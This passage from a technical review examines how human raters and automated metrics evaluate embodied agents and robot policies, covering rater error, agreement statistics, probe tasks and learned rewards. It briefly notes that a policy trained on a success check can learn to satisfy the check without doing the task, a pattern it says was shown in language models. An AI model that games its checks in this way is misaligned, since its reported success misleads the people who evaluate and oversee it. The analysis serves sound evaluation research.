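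Sites can still differ after the tasks are modelled. For example, evaluators at one laboratory may care more about speed, and those at another about gentle handling. A hundred comparisons by one person in one room are also less informative about robots in general than a hundred spread over many people and rooms. Resampling whole sites, rather than single comparisons, when calculating the interval can account for this, but with only seven sites the interval would be rough.

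### Testing whether a learned reward helped

None of these rankings isolates the effect of a learned reward. The BASALT entries differed in their networks, scripts and use of the recordings. RoboArena and RobotArena ∞ compared policies built in different ways, so a policy could win because of its pretrained model or how it represents actions.

A better test would compare the same agent before and after training on the learned reward. Both versions should have the same network and sensor inputs. As with RECAP, a gain might also come from the extra data, so a third version should get the same data and training time without the learned reward.

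Both versions need to start from the same conditions, and on a real robot they should run in random order, as in the *CriticHack* trials. Neither the raters nor the person who resets the scene should know which version is which. Hiding the names may not be enough, because if people in the laboratory know that the newly trained agent moves faster, they will recognise it. Raters from outside the project who have never seen either version are less likely to recognise the new agent.

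The researchers should also decide the number of comparisons beforehand. If the new version truly wins 60% of the comparisons that don't end in a draw, they need about 200 such comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the 2022 BASALT competition, 37% of all answers were draws. At that rate, they would need about 310 comparisons in total.

Evaluators who compare agents side by side would still need to record whether each attempt succeeded. A robot that gets a little further than its earlier version on most attempts could win 60% of the comparisons between them and still fail to finish the task nine times out of ten.

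## How reliable the human judgements are

Someone asks an agent to arrange three potted plants in a row, the agent leaves one on its side, and a rater marks the attempt as a failure. That verdict may be wrong, a second rater may disagree with it, and the first rater may give a different verdict a month later. Even if all raters agree every time, the person who wanted the row may not have cared whether the plants stood upright.

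Researchers can measure a rater's accuracy on recordings whose correct labels they know. They can measure agreement by giving one recording to two raters, and consistency by giving it to the same rater twice. None of these checks shows whether the question raters are asked captures what people want. Raters can also agree and still be wrong, for example when the camera view hides a failed grasp from all of them.

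### How often raters are right

In the STS, the Interactive Agents Team measures raters' accuracy directly by mixing reference episodes with known labels at random into their work. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that raters reach close to 90% balanced accuracy on these episodes. Balanced accuracy is the average of $a$, the share of real successes that raters mark as successes, and $b$, the share of real failures that they mark as failures. A rater who called everything a success would get 50%, even if most of the episodes were successes.

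The team concludes that rating errors add little variance to its results. That seems right for a score averaged over 1,600 continuations, but the errors also shift the average itself. If an agent really succeeds at a rate $p$, its expected score is

$$s=a\,p+(1-b)(1-p).$$

If raters correctly judge 90% of successes and 90% of failures, they will measure a real improvement of 10 percentage points as 8. An agent that succeeds in 60% of its attempts scores 58%, with 54 points from successes that raters recognise and 4 from failures that they wrongly pass. An agent that succeeds in 70% scores 66%.

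Strict or lenient raters can have the same balanced accuracy:

| Raters | Right on successes | Right on failures | Score of the 60% agent | Score of the 70% agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 90% | 90% | 58% | 66% |
| Strict | 82% | 98% | 50% | 58% |
| Lenient | 98% | 82% | 66% | 74% |

The gap is 8 points in every row because it equals the real difference multiplied by $a+b-1$, which is 0.8 whenever balanced accuracy is 90%. Random errors of this kind make agents look more alike than they are but do not change their order. The team would need about 56% more continuations to detect the smaller gap equally reliably. The scores are less trustworthy than the gap because the same agent can score 50% or 66% depending on who judges it.

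Evaluators' mistakes similarly shrink the measured difference between agents in side-by-side comparisons. If a new agent is better in 60% of comparisons and evaluators pick the wrong agent one time in ten, it wins 58%, and its measured lead falls from 70 Elo points to 56.

### A hundred failed human attempts

The team also had people attempt the STS scenarios, and raters marked a surprising number of these attempts as failures. To find out why, the team reviewed a random sample of 100 attempts marked as failures, and attributed 59 to the player and 41 to the rating.

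| Source | Cause | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Made no attempt at the task | 25 |
| Player | Was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| Player | Ran out of time | 13 |
| Player | Could not control the avatar | 2 |
| Rating | Rater was overly strict | 15 |
| Rating | Case was ambiguous | 15 |
| Rating | Rater marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

The 11 mistakes are the only clear-cut rating errors. Most of the ambiguous cases depended on an object's colour (pink or off-white, for example) or on how many objects a room contained when some were out of sight. Strict raters failed players for typing an unnecessary message or for placing objects untidily, as in the team's example of the sideways potted plant.

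The sample contains only failures, so the 41% applies only to failed attempts. People scored about 73% on this suite, so about 27% of their attempts failed. If the sample is representative, plain mistakes affected about 3% of all attempts, and rating problems of every kind affected about 11%.

These figures fit the reference episodes reasonably well. If raters are right 90% of the time on both successes and failures, a score of 73% implies that people actually succeeded in about 79% of their attempts and that raters wrongly failed about 8% of all attempts. The 8% figure lies between 3% and 11%, as it should if only some of the strict and ambiguous verdicts count as errors.

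The review could not find failures that raters had wrongly marked as successes. Under the same assumption, these would make up about 2% of all attempts. They partly offset the successes wrongly marked as failures, so adding the 11 points back to the human score would make it too high.

### What "human level" means on this suite

The team's agents had roughly matched the average person's 73%, but that is a low standard. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* also claims that experts can come close to 100%, although it doesn't show the data.

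Applying the sample's proportions to the 27 points that people lost gives a rough idea of the human performance that the agents had matched. About 7 points came from people who made no attempt, 9 from players who were clumsy, slow or unable to control the avatar, and 11 from disputed ratings. Excluding the recordings in which nobody tried, the human average would be about 78%. If every disputed failure also counted as a success, it would be about 90%. The same recordings could therefore support a human baseline anywhere from 73% to 90%.

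Correcting only the human score for overly strict verdicts would bias the comparison in favor of humans, because raters presumably judge agents too strictly at times as well. Leaving out people who made no attempt is easier to defend if the aim is to compare ability, since their scores don't show how hard the task is.

The expert result also suggests that raters don't wrongly fail one success in ten regardless of how it looks, because even a perfect player would then score only about 90%. Either the reference episodes are harder to judge than most, or raters make most of their mistakes on untidy attempts, which experts seldom produce. In the second case, an agent that learns to act more neatly will score higher both because it succeeds more often and because raters wrongly fail fewer of its successes. The measured difference between agents could then be larger than the simple calculation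 predicts.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* claims only that its agents beat the *average* player, and only in some of its tests. In one of these, tower-building, the study's raters judged that the agent built better towers than the people who took part. Testing whether it builds better towers than people are capable of building would require players who had practised with the controls and were motivated to succeed.

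Human solvers scored 96% or 97% in live evaluation, compared with 73% before. The instructions, the time available and the judges all differed, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the rating.

### How far raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of recordings on which two raters give the same verdict, but they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as

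$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if the two raters judged independently of each other. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The guide calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable and values above 0.8 strong.

Kappa depends partly on how accurate the raters are. Suppose half of the attempts are successes and two raters are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. They are both right on 81% of attempts and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Chance agreement is 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.64. Raters who tend to make the same mistakes would agree more often without being more accurate.

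*RoboGaze* (2026) measured agreement on 914 clips, each of which two annotators judged independently. It evaluates robot world models, which generate video of what would happen as a robot acts, so its annotators also looked for physically implausible events and objects that changed for no apparent reason.

| What the annotators judged | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there was a failure, all clips | Kappa | 0.74 |
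| The same, clips of up to 15 seconds | Kappa | 0.77 |
| The same, clips of more than 80 seconds | Kappa | 0.63 |
| Whether there was a failure in task progress | Kappa | 0.79 |
| When the failure happened | Overlap in time | 0.61 |
| How severe it was | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.58 |

The overlap is the time both annotators marked divided by the time either marked. Annotators agreed fairly well that something had gone wrong, but less well on when it happened or how bad it was. Agreement also fell steadily as clips got longer. Playhouse episodes last five minutes, so raters who mark progress throughout an episode may well agree less than these annotators did. STS raters have an easier job because they judge one instruction at a time.

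Raters agree poorly on timing, which is another reason to train a reward model on the order of events, as the IBT model does, rather than on the exact moment a rater clicks.

*RoboFAC* (2025), a framework for analysing robot failures, reports higher agreement on the quality of recorded robot attempts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86. The researchers used these ratings to discard 3,809 recordings and keep 8,559. Alpha is

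$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement to expect by chance. It works with any number of raters, even if some have skipped some of the recordings. Here the size of a disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings, so a 1 against a 2 counts as 1, and a 1 against a 3 counts as 4. Raters who are often one step apart but rarely further can still get a high alpha. A yes-or-no verdict has no near misses, so it would be a mistake to conclude from 0.86 and 0.74 that the *RoboFAC* raters were the more reliable ones.

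Kappa and alpha also drop when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of chatbots, raters agreed 95.57% of the time about one behaviour, yet alpha was only 0.101. This will affect evaluations of embodied agents more as the agents improve. If two raters each pass 95% of an agent's attempts, they should agree on 90.5% of them by chance. If they agree on 92%, kappa is only 0.16. The raters may be no worse than before, but there are few failures left to test whether they can recognise one. Researchers should therefore report the raw agreement and the success rate alongside kappa.

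The robot arenas provide less evidence about agreement between judges than their size suggests. In RoboArena, one evaluator runs and judges each comparison, so there is no second judgement to compare. Atreya and colleagues store the recordings, so other people could judge them again. RobotArena ∞ has about eight judgements for each combination of a scene and a pair of policies, which is enough to calculate agreement, but Jangir and colleagues concentrate on the ranking and its confidence intervals.

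A ranking can be stable even when raters often disagree. If people picked the better of two policies only 60% of the time, 583 comparisons would still almost certainly identify it. But the individual judgements would be unreliable, and a reward model trained on a few hundred of them would have much noisier data than the stable ranking suggests.

Wan and colleagues found that papers throughout robotics research often report how well an automated scorer agrees with people, but far less often report the error rate of those people.

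### Raters who change over time

Live scores in the Playhouse varied between sessions with the same setter. Setters improvise their instructions, which must cause some of that variation, so the variation alone does not measure how consistently a setter scores. Recordings allow a cleaner test, in which a rater judges the same video twice without being told it is a repeat.

Drift matters most when researchers compare agents that they tested months apart. Suppose the raters gradually become more lenient, going from 90% accuracy on both successes and failures to 95% on successes and 85% on failures. An agent that really succeeds 60% of the time would score 58% before the change and 63% after it. Balanced accuracy is 90% in both periods, so a team that monitored only that number would miss the drift.

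Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately, partly because they harm the policy in different ways when researchers use the verdicts to select its training data. The policy learns from a failure if a rater passes a failed attempt, but only loses a useful example if the rater rejects a good one.

### Ten attempts at one scenario

Random rating errors are one reason to distrust a small difference. Another is that attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, and the 1,620 continuations in the harder STS suite come from only 162 scenarios.

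At a success rate of 50%, the standard error of 1,620 independent results would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1620}}=1.2\text{ points}.$$

If attempts at the same scenario are correlated, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, where $m$ is the number of attempts per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them. With ten attempts and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is $\sqrt{5.5}$, or about 2.3, and the standard error becomes 2.9 points. The 1,620 continuations then contain about as much information as 295 independent ones. The correlation of 0.5 is illustrative but not extreme. An agent that succeeds 85% of the time on half of the scenarios and 15% of the time on the other half would produce roughly that correlation.

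Rating error and clustering can combine to hide a real improvement. If ratings are 90% accurate, a true rise from 60% to 70% appears as a rise from 58% to 66%. If two agents faced separate suites of this size and the correlation were 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points. The 8-point gap would barely be significant, though it would appear highly significant under the usual assumption of independence.

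Agents in the STS face the same scenarios, and a scenario that is hard for one agent is often hard for another. Researchers can therefore compare two agents more precisely by subtracting one's success rate from the other's within each scenario and calculating the standard error from the 162 differences. The published error bars for the original suite instead treat all 1,600 continuations as independent results, so they understate the uncertainty about new scenarios.

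Verdicts from the same rater can also be correlated. If 20 people judge 81 continuations each, a strict person lowers 81 results. Even a correlation of 0.02 would raise the standard error from 1.2 to 2.0 points. The simplest precaution is to give every rater an equal share of each agent's continuations, so that each rater's strictness or leniency affects all the agents equally.

### Knowing which agent is which

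The errors described so far affect the ratings of both agents equally, but an error that depends on which agent the rater is watching can make equally good agents appear to differ.

Suppose two agents are equally good and one attempt in ten could reasonably be judged either way. A rater who expects the new agent to be better passes 80% of its doubtful attempts but only 40% of the old agent's, so the new agent scores 4 percentage points higher. With 1,600 continuations per agent, that difference would be statistically significant if the results were independent. Collecting more continuations would only make the false difference look more certain.

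This can happen even when the rater is honest. In the review of human failures, 30 of the 100 involved strict or ambiguous verdicts, which shows how much room raters have for judgement. Someone who has spent months training the new agent will probably find it easier to excuse a plant left lying on its side.

Raters can also be biased against an agent. Someone who has just watched a very capable agent may judge its next small mistake too harshly, and researchers who worry about favouring their own agent may rate it too low. Since nobody can predict the size or even the direction of the bias, researchers cannot reliably correct for it afterwards.

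### When raters agree on the wrong question

Human judgements can be reliable and still leave out something that people care about. RoboArena's evaluators often preferred one of two policies that they had given the same progress score, so even if they had agreed perfectly on progress, the scores would not have captured a difference that mattered to them.

When evaluators decide for themselves what makes one policy better, they can consider things the researchers forgot, but their disagreements become harder to interpret. If one evaluator prefers the faster robot and another prefers the gentler one, neither is wrong, so a reference label could not settle the disagreement. Averaging their answers would hide that they want different things.

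The same problem arises with the strict STS raters. Failing an attempt because of an unnecessary chat message seems excessive if the question is whether the agent moved the object, but more reasonable if the question is whether the agent was pleasant to work with. The researchers have to decide which question they meant to ask before they call the verdict an error.

### What the remedies can do

**Reference episodes** let researchers detect careless raters and estimate both error rates. With those estimates, they can also correct a score by solving the earlier equation for the real success rate:

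$$p=\frac{s-(1-b)}{a+b-1}.$$

If raters are 90% accurate on both successful and failed attempts, the correction changes a score of 58% back to 60%. It increases the uncertainty as well as the gap between scores, so it doesn't make a weak result stronger. It also assumes that raters make the same errors on the agent's attempts as on the reference episodes. If researchers choose only obvious successes and failures as references, because those are easy to label, they will overestimate the raters' accuracy on other attempts.

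Jangir and colleagues' entrance quiz required people to judge at least eight of ten obvious pairs correctly. Someone who picked a robot at random each time would have only about a 5% chance of passing, so the quiz is good at excluding people who aren't paying attention. But because the pairs are obvious, passing is little evidence of how well someone judges close contests.

Several raters can outvote a careless one. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 97% of the time, and a real rise of 10 points appears as 9.4 points instead of the 8 seen with one rater. But this takes three times as many verdicts. If researchers only want to compare two agents, they usually learn more by collecting the extra verdicts on new scenarios, provided that finding scenarios and running the agents takes little effort. Extra raters are most useful for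 judging a sample of the recordings to find out how much people disagree and about what.

A majority vote won't help much when half the raters see an object as pink and half see it as white. It records a two-to-one split as an ordinary success or failure, which hides the useful information that the raters disagreed. Researchers could keep the individual votes or offer a "can't tell" option, as Christiano and colleagues did.

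Blinding means raters don't know which agent they are watching, so that knowledge can't bias them. It is fairly easy with recordings, because raters need only the video and the instruction, and researchers can mix the agents' recordings in random order. Researchers can also guard against drift in the raters' judgements by including some recordings of the old agent whenever they test a new one, so that any change affects both agents' ratings. Blinded raters still make ordinary mistakes, which can make a real difference between agents look smaller than it is.

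Clearer criteria could address much of the disagreement in the STS review. The team could specify whether plants have to stand upright and tell raters to ignore unnecessary messages. It could also rewrite scenarios in which the colour or number of objects is debatable. Simpler questions may help too, as they did for the annotators in *Grana*.

However, detailed rules can make raters agree on the wrong verdict. A rule that every object must stand upright would make raters agree about the potted plants, but they would also have to fail an agent that had done exactly what the speaker wanted. With enough rules of this kind, raters would be applying a programmed reward by hand, with the same difficulty in deciding what counts as "near". It is probably better to write rules for recurring disputes and leave the rest to the raters' judgement.

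Written reasons are easy to add. Jangir and colleagues, who asked for them mainly to keep workers attentive, report a gain in accuracy but don't say how large it was. A gain is plausible, since a worker who has to describe what each robot did must watch both videos. Reasons also help researchers find poor answers afterwards, as in the 2022 BASALT competition. Researchers can also use a reason such as "the plant fell over" to see which standard the rater applied and decide whether it was the one they intended.

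## How automated metrics compare with human judgement

Human raters are slow and make mistakes. A program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to rerun, so researchers use automated measures alongside human judgement and often instead of it. But the program may consistently measure something slightly different from what people care about.

### The probability of recorded human actions

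Researchers have a ready-made measure for a cloned agent. They keep some recordings of people out of training, feed them to the agent moment by moment, and average the log-probability it gives to whatever the person did next. They can compute this average throughout training, and *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* recommends it for checking whether the algorithm works and deciding when to stop training.

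In the recordings used in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, however, people moved, turned or grasped something at only a small share of time steps. The agents chose 15 actions a second, so a 20-second task involved 300 decisions, and perhaps only one of them was a grasp.

Suppose a person fetches a cup in such a recording, and two agents predict the person's actions.

| | Probability of the person's action at each of 299 uneventful moments | Probability of the grasp | Average log-probability |
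|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 1% | −0.066 |
| Agent B | 93% | 90% | −0.073 |

Agent A has the better score because it is slightly better at predicting when nothing happens, but it has hardly learned to pick up the cup.

The measure also penalises harmless differences. An agent that would close its hand a third of a second later than the person did gives the recorded grasp a low probability, even though it would end up holding the same cup. Because the agent always receives the person's history, the measure never tests whether the agent can recover from its own mistakes.

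*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* cites a result, the performance difference lemma, that helps explain what is missing:

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi}=\sum_{s}\pi^*(s)\sum_{a}\big(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The left side is the gap between the average value a person achieves, $V^{\pi^*}$, and the agent's, $V^{\pi}$. On the right, $\pi^*(s)$ is how often the person is in situation $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value the agent would achieve after taking action $a$ there. If every action leads to the same value, the inner sum is zero, so the agent loses nothing by acting differently from the person.

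The choice of action matters at the grasp. If grasping gives a 90% chance of success and waiting gives 10%, the inner sum is 0.79 for agent A and 0.08 for agent B. The average log-probability misses this difference because it ignores $Q$. Researchers could weight each action by its value, but that requires a way to score success, which they lacked in the first place.

### Scripted probe tasks

In a scripted probe task, a program gives the instruction and checks the result. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team used six of these, called Go, Lift, Position, Color, Count and Exist. In Position, for example, the program picks two objects in the room and tells the agent to put one next to the other. Scores on such tasks are easier to interpret than log-probabilities, because a low score on Count suggests the agent is bad at counting.

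Defining success is still difficult. If the lifting check requires half a metre, an agent that lifts an armchair by 40 centimetres fails, though most people would say that it lifted the chair. Open-ended questions, such as the team's example "what are you looking at right now", are even harder because it is difficult to program a check that accepts every reasonable answer.

Probes also cover only a small part of what people ask for. An agent designed to be excellent at moving objects but unable to speak would score high on a lifting probe and be useless to anyone who asked it a question. The team adds that researchers cannot know which probes will agree with human judgement before building them.

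### A simulator's success check

Benchmarks for robot policies usually have a similar check built into the simulator. In LIBERO, a widely used benchmark, each task has a condition on the positions of objects, and the benchmark reports the share of attempts that meet it. The physics engine supplies exact positions. With a real robot, researchers would have to estimate these positions from camera images, so Wan and colleagues treat this kind of check as limited to simulation.

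Such checks typically cover only the final state. If the condition is that the cup is on the shelf, a robot can pass even if it knocked plates onto the floor along the way. Some benchmarks assess more of the attempt. VLABench and GenManip split long tasks into stages and give partial credit, while SafeManip checks the whole recording for safety violations. These additions help, but they can catch only problems that someone specified in advance.

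An error in a benchmark's success check affects every policy the benchmark ranks. Wan and colleagues found that benchmarks report policies' success rates much more often than the check's error rate. MimicGen, which generates robot demonstrations, also uses a success check to decide which ones to keep, so the same kind of error can get into the training data.

Some researchers also train policies on the simulator's success check. SimpleVLA-RL, for instance, uses it as the only reward. A policy trained this way could learn to satisfy the check without doing the task, and the benchmark would record this as an improvement. Wan and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated this pattern in language models on reasoning tasks, but not yet in robot policies.

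### How closely each measure follows live evaluation

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compared its measures with live evaluation across a set of its agents, using Spearman's rank correlation. This correlation is 1 if two measures rank the agents in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Needs human raters | Rank correlation with live evaluation | Reported p-value | Rough 95% interval |
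|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of human actions | No | 0.46 | .045 | 0.01 to 0.76 |
| Scripted probe tasks | No | 0.64 | .003 | 0.26 to 0.85 |
| STS | Yes | 0.81 | <.001 | 0.56 to 0.92 |

The STS has the highest correlation, but it isn't an automated measure because people still rate every continuation. Among fully automated measures, the probes have the highest correlation, at 0.64.

The paper's text does not state how many agents these correlations cover, but the p-values fit about 19. The intervals in the table assume that number. To get them, we convert each correlation $r$ to

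$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or 0.25 for 19 agents. For the probes, $z$ is 0.76 and its interval runs from 0.27 to 1.25, which converts back to correlations between 0.26 and 0.85. This is only an approximation for rank correlations, and if anything it makes the intervals a little too narrow.

The intervals for the probes and the STS overlap a lot, but that doesn't settle whether one is better, because both correlations use the same agents and the same live scores. If setters happened to be too generous to one agent, the error would affect both correlations, often in the same direction. Comparing the two intervals ignores this shared error. A paired test accounts for it by including the correlation between the STS and the probes.

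The paper reports no paired test of the difference between the correlations of 0.81 and 0.64. It does report that the STS agrees with the probes more closely than live evaluation does, so the correlation between the STS and the probes should be above 0.64. A standard test for correlations that share a variable gives a p-value for the difference of about 0.15 if this third correlation is 0.7, about 0.09 if it is 0.8, and about 0.02 if it is 0.9. Treating the first two correlations as if they came from separate groups of agents would give a p-value of 0.30.

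The STS probably tracks live evaluation better than the probes do, but the published figures do not establish this. Its advantage over log-probabilities is better supported, because the p-value is below 0.05 for any plausible value of the third correlation. If that correlation is 0.7, the team would have needed about 64 agents, 45 more than it had, for an 80% chance of confirming the advantage over the probes. At roughly 183 hours of play per agent, the extra agents would have taken more than 8,000 hours.

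### What a single correlation can hide

A measure can have a high correlation across all agents and still fail to rank the good ones. Suppose a measure perfectly separates ten bad agents from ten good ones but orders the agents within each group randomly. Its rank correlation would still average 0.75, higher than the probes achieved. But it would not help researchers choose between two good agents, which is the choice they face most often once their agents work reasonably well.

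Many of the team's stronger agents had log-probabilities close to the best achievable value, so the measure was informative mainly for weak agents. The probes also became less reliable once agents reached a certain level of competence. The team's best agent was too slow for live evaluation, so the correlations could not include it.

The STS agreed better with human judgement across the range, but the team based many of its categories on the prompts used in live evaluation, which makes agreement more likely. The team also points out that researchers can choose or filter scenarios to increase the correlation further. That is a sensible way to build a test, as long as they then measure the correlation on agents that weren't used to choose the scenarios. Otherwise, they may have selected scenarios that suit only the agents they already had.

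The two automated measures may also be more useful together than alone. Their correlation with each other was not significant (p = .35), which for 19 agents implies a value of about 0.23, so they seem to measure different things. By the usual formula for combining two predictors, their best weighted sum would correlate at about 0.72 with live evaluation on these agents, without any human ratings. The correlation would probably be lower on new agents, because the weights would have been fitted to the old ones.

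### An agent trained on the probes' own rewards

The correlation of 0.64 also comes from agents that had not been trained to do well on the probes. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows what can happen when agents are trained to do so.

The team first used the six probes only as a test. On Position, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates. Adding reinforcement learning on the learned reward roughly doubled its success rate. The resulting BC+RL agent, which had never received a reward from any of the probes, beat the cloned agent on all six. It also beat a cloned agent more than twice its size.

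The team then trained another agent by reinforcement learning on the probes' programmed rewards. This agent did well on the six probes but poorly on the recordings from the harder STS scenarios. The BC+RL agent, which used the learned reward, improved on both. The paper describes the scripted-reward agent as struggling when it interacts with humans, but its evidence comes from these recordings, not live play.

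One such agent can noticeably change how useful a measure looks. If the probe scores and live scores of 19 agents have a rank correlation of 0.64, adding an agent that comes first on the probes and last with people lowers the correlation to 0.41. The original figure is still correct, but it only applies to agents developed in the same way as those 19. A team that starts to optimise a measure has to check again that it matches human judgement.

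The experiment is less conclusive about why the scripted-reward agent failed. The team suggests that the agent could not generalise to the variety of requests in the scenarios. This is plausible, because it had practised on six kinds of task with computer-generated instructions, while the BC+RL agent had practised on thousands of instructions that people had made up. But the two agents also differed in who defined success. Training a third agent on the six probe tasks with the learned reward could have separated the effect of narrow practice from the effect of crude checks.

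The probes were still useful when no agent was trained on them. They ranked the BC+RL agent above the cloned agent, the IBT reward model above the autoregressive one, and larger agents above smaller ones. Human ratings of STS recordings gave the same ranking in each comparison.

### Predicting the verdict itself

Another approach is to train a model to predict a person's verdict. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* did this in 2020. It reports that its evaluation models' ratings agreed well with human judgement, and concludes that researchers could use them to evaluate new agents without additional effort.

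These models do not seem to have replaced human raters. Two years later, the team was still collecting about 1,600 human verdicts for each agent on the STS. It was also exploring a more limited form of automation, in which a model would predict success only on existing scenarios. This should be easier than judging arbitrary behaviour, because people would already have judged many attempts at the same instruction in the same room. With 500 agents and ten attempts each, every existing scenario would have about 5,000 human verdicts, while a new one would start with none.

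How closely a reward model must agree with people depends on what it is used for. As with human raters, errors that are equally common for every agent shrink the measured differences between agents but don't change their order, so a model that misjudges one attempt in four can still rank agents correctly. But if one agent's failures look unusually like successes, the model will score that agent too high.

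Wan and colleagues describe AutoEval, which applies this approach to physical robots. The system runs a policy for a fixed time, then uses a learned classifier to label the final state as a success or failure. Nobody has to watch, so a robot can in principle be tested overnight.

A classifier that uses only the final state can't account for how the robot reached it. In RoboArena's drawer trial, for example, AutoEval's classifier would probably have given both policies the same result, because the drawer ended up in much the same position. But the evaluator clearly preferred the policy that went straight to the drawer.

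The classifier's errors may also depend on the policy. Suppose two policies each succeed in 70% of trials, but one of them leaves its arm in front of the cup after a fifth of its successes, and the classifier counts those trials as failures. That policy would score 56% and the other 70%. Researchers could catch this by having people judge a sample of trials, but they would need to check the classifier's accuracy separately for each policy, because its overall accuracy might still look quite good.

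### Learning from preferences and measuring success

Researchers who train robots on human preferences do not always ask people whether they prefer the result, and sometimes they do not need to.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, wanted to reduce the number of preferences needed to train a robot. Their method starts with a rough reward that someone can write down in advance, such as the negative distance between the robot's hand and an object. A network then learns a correction from preferences, and the robot trains on the sum:

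$$\hat r(s,a)=r^0(s,a)+r'(s,a,r^0(s,a)),$$

where $r^0$ is the rough reward and $r'$ is the correction, which is limited to values between −1 and 1.

In most of the experiments, a program supplied the preferences by comparing segments of behaviour using a reward hidden from the robot. In another experiment, five volunteers supplied 400 preferences to teach a simulated arm to open a window. Nobody judged the trained robots in any of the experiments. The researchers measured success rates and, for the walking robots, total reward.

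A success rate was enough to answer most of Cao and colleagues' questions. On a real robot arm, they counted a trial as a success if the cube ended up within 5 centimetres of its goal. The hardest task was to pick up the cube and move it. After 800,000 steps of training in simulation, their policy succeeded in 95% of real trials, compared with 0% for PEBBLE, the method they built on, so human judges weren't needed to decide which policy was better at this task.

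Their result for pushing the cube is less clear, at 95% against 90%. The paper describes 100 trials for each figure, but several of its percentages, such as 93.3% and 41.6%, can't come from 100 trials but fit 60. With 60 trials, the standard error of the 5-point difference is nearly 5 points.

Total reward is harder to interpret than success. In the walking task for a simulated four-legged robot, the reward at each step is

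$$\frac{1+u}{2}\times\min\big(\max(v+0.5,\,0),\,1\big),$$

where $u$ is 1 when the robot is perfectly upright and $v$ is its forward speed in metres per second. A robot that stands upright and never takes a step gets 0.5 at every step, which is half the maximum total for a walking task. Someone who saw only the total might think that the robot had half learned to walk.

The volunteers' choices are another reason for caution. The interface showed them each segment's total reward as a guide for close cases. In comparisons like the one Cao and colleagues illustrate, most people still preferred the segment with the lower total, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. People may therefore not choose the policy that earns more reward.

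### What blind comparisons added

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) asked people about the final policies. Their simulated robot drives across open ground to a goal while avoiding obstacles. The training data contained 350 human comparisons of pairs of drives, with reasons for each choice such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The researchers then trained the robot on a programmed task reward plus the learned reward, with the learned reward weighted by 0.1 or 0.2.

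Nayak and colleagues' first comparison used only automated measures. Adding the learned reward raised success from 67.5% to 77.5% and shortened the average path from 11.02 to 10.92. They interpret this as closer alignment with human preferences. But the task reward already encouraged the robot to reach the goal without a collision, so the robot may only have become better at its original task. The difference in path length is also much smaller than the variation between test scenes.

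The blind comparisons provide more direct evidence. Three annotators watched matched pairs of drives labelled only A and B and chose the better one, or skipped the pair. The policies they compared came from four ways of training the reward model. One used preferences only, one added the reasons, one added a penalty that keeps the learned reward small and smooth, and one added both.

| Weight of learned reward | Reward model trained on | Clearance from obstacles | Path length | Success | Preferred by annotators |
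|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Preferences only | 1.82 | 11.44 | 66.7% | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | With reasons | 1.90 | 11.25 | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| 0.1 | With penalty | 1.80 | 11.16 | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | With both | 1.99 | 11.29 | 78.3% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Preferences only | 1.78 | 11.72 | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| 0.2 | With reasons | 2.01 | 11.65 | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| 0.2 | With penalty | 2.05 | 12.04 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
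| 0.2 | With both | 2.18 | 11.20 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The paper does not say what each policy was compared with. The percentages are consistent with the other three policies at each weight all being compared with the preferences-only policy. At a weight of 0.1, for example, those three won 67% of the time on average, and the preferences-only policy won 33%. If so, the percentages at the two weights were measured against different policies and are not directly comparable. The annotators also never compared any of these policies with one trained on the task reward alone, so the comparisons do not show whether people like the learned reward's effect on the robot.

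Each automated measure would have missed something the annotators noticed. At a weight of 0.2, adding reasons raised success by only 3 points, yet annotators preferred the new policy two-thirds of the time. At 0.1, the penalty barely changed clearance, but annotators preferred the policy with the penalty 68% of the time. At 0.2, the policy with the penalty took longer paths than the preferences-only policy but still won 82% of its comparisons. Path lengths vary so much between scenes that the difference in length may be due to chance, which is a good reason not to use path length as a stand-in for human approval.

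At a weight of 0.2, annotators liked the policy with the penalty and the policy with both additions about equally, even though the first succeeded 8 percentage points more often. The second kept further from obstacles and took shorter paths, which may have made up for its failures. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only three annotators, though none of them knew which policy was which.

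Cao and colleagues could define success as a cube within 5 centimetres of its goal because that was the whole task. Nayak and colleagues wanted a robot whose driving looks safe and sensible to people, and clearance and path length capture only parts of that. For goals that depend on human judgement, automated measures are most useful early on. DeepMind's team used log-probabilities and probes during training to spot agents that were likely to be particularly bad, so that its raters could spend their time on agents that might be good.

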